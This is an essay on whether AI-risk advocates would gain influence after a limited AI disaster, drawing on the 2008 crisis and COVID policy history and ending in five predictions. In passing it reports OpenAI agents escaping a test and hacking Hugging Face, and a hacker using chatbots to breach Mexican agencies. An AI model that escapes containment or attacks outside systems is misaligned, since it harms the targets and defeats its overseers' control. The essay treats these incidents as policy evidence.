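The two crises are probably a fair guide to how much influence AI risk advocates would gain after a limited disaster, such as an AI cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity. They are a poor guide to a disaster in which people lose control of AI for good, because nobody would then be able to reward those who had warned of it.

### Why the record might carry over

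Some of the officials who would respond to an AI disaster have already shown how they treat warnings. The Trump administration emptied the White House pandemic office in 2025. In October 2026 it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" for advanced AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three already held high office, and none had become known for warning about AI. Barack Obama similarly made Timothy Geithner his Treasury secretary in 2009 rather than choosing someone who had foreseen the crash.

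Voters, who have rewarded presidents for disaster relief but not for preparedness, would probably not notice a law that prevented an AI disaster either.

Congress's behaviour since July 2026 also looks familiar. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Two days later members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). But by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Within a week of the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had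 gone to Washington to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, which was involved in the hack (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

Interest has not faded yet. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November and cited the July hack as a reason (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Four months after the hack, it is too early to tell whether AI will follow the cycle of panic and neglect.

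A former head of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, expects officials to wait for serious harm before holding hearings and appointing a commission (Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, 2026). The article's precedents include the 11 September attacks, the Challenger explosion and the 2008 crisis. Someone foresaw each of these disasters, but they all still happened, so they cannot show how often officials act in time.

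### Why AI might be different

The rewards in the earlier cases took years to arrive, and some AI disasters would not leave that much time. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." If they are right, an AI able to defeat humanity would not first make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and investigate.

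AI might also advance faster than governments can respond, even without a sudden disaster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Each improvement adds to the number and quality of automated researchers, but new ideas also get harder to find. A quantity called r measures the balance between these two effects. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

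Chan and colleagues admit that this rests on limited data. Researchers might run short of computing power for experiments, or some tasks might be hard to automate. Several of the group work for AI companies, though others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, do not. They conclude that governments need to prepare measures in advance, because they could not design them while the acceleration was happening. This conclusion holds even if the acceleration is much milder.

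Another difference is that many of the people warning about AI work for the companies they are warning about. HBOS and Citigroup pushed out their internal critics, but OpenAI itself asked Congress in September 2026 to make testing, independent assessment and incident reporting compulsory (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Jacob Coxon's resignation led senators of both parties to back a bill, which no banker's resignation did before 2008.

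But working inside an AI company could hurt these people after a disaster. If Anthropic's AI caused one, Dario Amodei would have both predicted the danger and helped create it. The closest precedent is Peter Daszak. The US government barred him from federal funding, although nobody had shown that his group's research in Wuhan caused COVID-19.

Governments have also created AI institutions without waiting for a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how experts raised the alarm in 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks later that year, and a group of governments agreed in May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements waited much longer for a response, which came after about a decade and only once there had been a crash. The American AI institute is small, however. It gets about $10 million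 a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

### How long the earlier changes took

The table shows how quickly three of the earlier warnings led to adoption, and when the gains began to reverse. For Raghuram Rajan, "adoption" means a government post.

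| Case | Warning | Crisis | First adoption | Full effect | First reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | August 2005 | September 2008 | 2012: adviser in India's finance ministry | September 2013: central bank governor | September 2016: left office |
| BIS capital buffer | October 1999 | September 2008 | End of 2010: Basel III | 2018: Britain's buffer reached 1% | Late 2025: US and Britain eased other capital rules, but kept the buffer |
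| US pandemic office | 2015 | March 2020 | December 2022: law passed | 2024: most staff | First half of 2025: emptied |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The count starts with Andrew Crockett's letter to the Basel Committee for the buffer and with Bill Gates's talk for the pandemic office, but virologists had been warning of pandemics since about 1990. The delays after each crisis are more informative. Regulators agreed on the buffer 27 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and Congress created the pandemic office 33 months after the World Health Organization first called COVID-19 a pandemic. The office then took more than a year to reach full strength, and the buffer took about eight years.

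The timescales forecast for AI progress are short by comparison. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI will, by the middle of 2028, complete research projects that take human experts months. If an AI disaster happened then and governments reacted at the same speed as before, they would adopt new rules between late 2030 and early 2031, and the rules would take full effect between about 2032 and 2038. If AI progress had sped up tenfold in the meantime, the rules would apply to systems their drafters had not imagined.

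Even a law passed now might come late. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills before Congress in December 2026. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast companies improve their models. The commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those other measures would start in July 2028, about the time the extrapolations point to.

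Presidents can act much faster than legislatures. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after Amazon found a way round the safeguards on one of them, and lifted the controls two weeks later. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The six signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The lags therefore suggest that binding rules will come late, not that governments will do nothing. However,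 the next president can drop such measures just as quickly.

### Whether a warning shot would help

Many advocates have hoped for a warning shot, a limited AI disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger is real. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts thought politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979. On this view, a shock briefly makes new laws possible, and people who have a proposal ready benefit. The hack of Hugging Face fits this pattern so far. On 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill to make companies report serious AI incidents, so CNAS could recommend it within a week of the news.

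Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a shock would bring a sensible response. Any disaster that people survive would probably involve a fairly weak AI, so politicians might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to design a disease, for example, AI companies could argue that they needed to build stronger AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory accident, and a ban on these experiments would have affected few researchers. Yet as of August 2025 the work continued in most of the world, though the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

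Soares had already used the pandemic as a guide to AI in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). One reader objected that COVID-19 is a single case, and that governments have sometimes taken strong action against threats. The objection is fair, and the financial crisis supports it, since regulators made banks hold much more capital afterwards.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if superintelligence had nothing to do with the disaster. Their precedent is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some officials had wanted to invade before the attacks. But Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for a disaster instead of preparing for one.

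*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more formal reason for doubt, using a model of rivals racing to build advanced AI. As an invented example, suppose building it first is worth 100 to a company and coming second is worth nothing. Whoever builds it, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each company 500. Winning is then worth 100 − 50 = 50 and losing is worth −50, so a company is 100 better off if it wins. If a warning shot convinces both companies that a disaster would cost 1,000, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −100. The difference is still 100, so neither company has any more reason to slow down.

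The warning shot makes matters worse if each company thinks it is more careful than its rival, because winning then becomes more advantageous. If each puts the risk of a disaster from its own AI at 5 percent and from its rival's at 10 percent, doubling the harm from a disaster raises the advantage of winning from 125 to 150. Anthropic's case for building AI at all rests on a belief of this kind.

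The result depends on somebody building the AI whatever happens. If the companies could make a binding agreement not to build it, each would gain nothing and risk nothing. At a 10 percent risk, that is worse than winning when a disaster means a loss of 500, but better than winning when the loss is more than 1,000. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* relies on this possibility in arguing that fear of losing control could lead countries to accept a moratorium out of self-interest. A law could also change the calculation by making a company pay for any disaster it causes. The SAFE AI Act would do this for harm that AI systems do to outsiders without being instructed to.

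### When people disagree about what happened

A warning shot works only if people recognise it as one. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot is by definition an incident in which the worst did not happen, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug.

Politicians and journalists had ignored several earlier incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes one between December 2025 and February 2026, in which a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. One explanation for the lack of attention is that little-known security firms released the details, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic announced the July incidents themselves and stressed their importance. Another is that the July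 hack was more alarming because no human directed it. If the first explanation is even partly right, AI companies have a good deal of control over which warnings the public hears, and so over who gets credit for them.

People who agreed that the Hugging Face hack was serious drew opposite lessons from it. Hugging Face had fought off the attack with a Chinese model, because the safeguards on American ones kept blocking its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead. Others doubted the warnings. When Coxon resigned, the conservative website Legal Insurrection ran an article headed *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026). After a larger disaster, some people would probably blame the company, some would blame foreign hackers,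 and some would suspect the advocates of planning it, as people suspected the organisers of Event 201.

Critics also accuse advocates of crying wolf, since companies keep releasing new models without catastrophe. Most prominent advocates have not given a date that has already passed. Hinton said in 2023 that AI could overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. Nobody can call that a false alarm until 2043, but until people can check the forecast, it does little for his credibility. Some campaigners have also weakened their case by asking for strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in use, which then did no great harm. People who hear many such requests for precautions may come to mistake them for predictions of disaster.

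### Five predictions

The two crises suggest what would happen after a limited AI disaster, meaning one that kills at least 1,000 people or does at least $100 billion of damage but leaves governments working. The first four predictions below apply only if such a disaster happens. All five could be wrong, and the thresholds are rough.

Advocates who already hold influential positions should be more likely to gain office than outsiders. Rajan was advising India's prime minister before his appointment, and BIS economists had colleagues on the committees that wrote the rules. Steve Keen and Dean Baker had neither advantage. The prediction is wrong if, two years after the disaster, at least half of the advocates who have gained government posts with power over AI had not previously worked for a government, an official advisory body or a leading AI company.

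If the two crises are a guide to AI, we would expect Congress to respond to an AI disaster within three years by passing a law based on a proposal published beforehand, or else to pass nothing important. A two-year limit would be too strict, because although the law creating Elizabeth Warren's consumer bureau took 22 months after Lehman's failure, the buffer and the pandemic office took longer. A major law that legislators drafted from scratch, or one that passed in the fifth year, would count against this prediction.

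Public anger will probably fall mainly on the people who run the response, whether or not they gave warnings beforehand. Anthony Fauci faced far more of it than Laurie Garrett did. For AI, the likely targets are members of the Super Intelligence Force and the heads of the companies that help it. This prediction rests on only a few cases, and it would be wrong if polls a year later showed that trust in well-known outside advocates had fallen as much as trust in those officials.

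Advocates will probably get little credit for a disaster unlike the one they described. The economists who expected the dollar to collapse gained nothing from the banking crisis, while Rajan, who had described something close to it, became famous. So if criminals used a fairly weak AI to shut down hospitals, people who had warned about cyberattacks would probably benefit more than Yudkowsky and Soares. A ban on superintelligence within three years of such an attack would refute this prediction. It is the least certain of the five predictions, because the invasion of Iraq shows that politicians can use a disaster to justify something they already wanted.

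The last prediction, which does not depend on a disaster, is that a president from the other party will close the Super Intelligence Force, merge it into another body or remove its staff within about 18 months of taking office, as happened to several White House health units. If a Democrat becomes president in January 2029 and the force still has its staff and its role in August 2030, the prediction will have failed.
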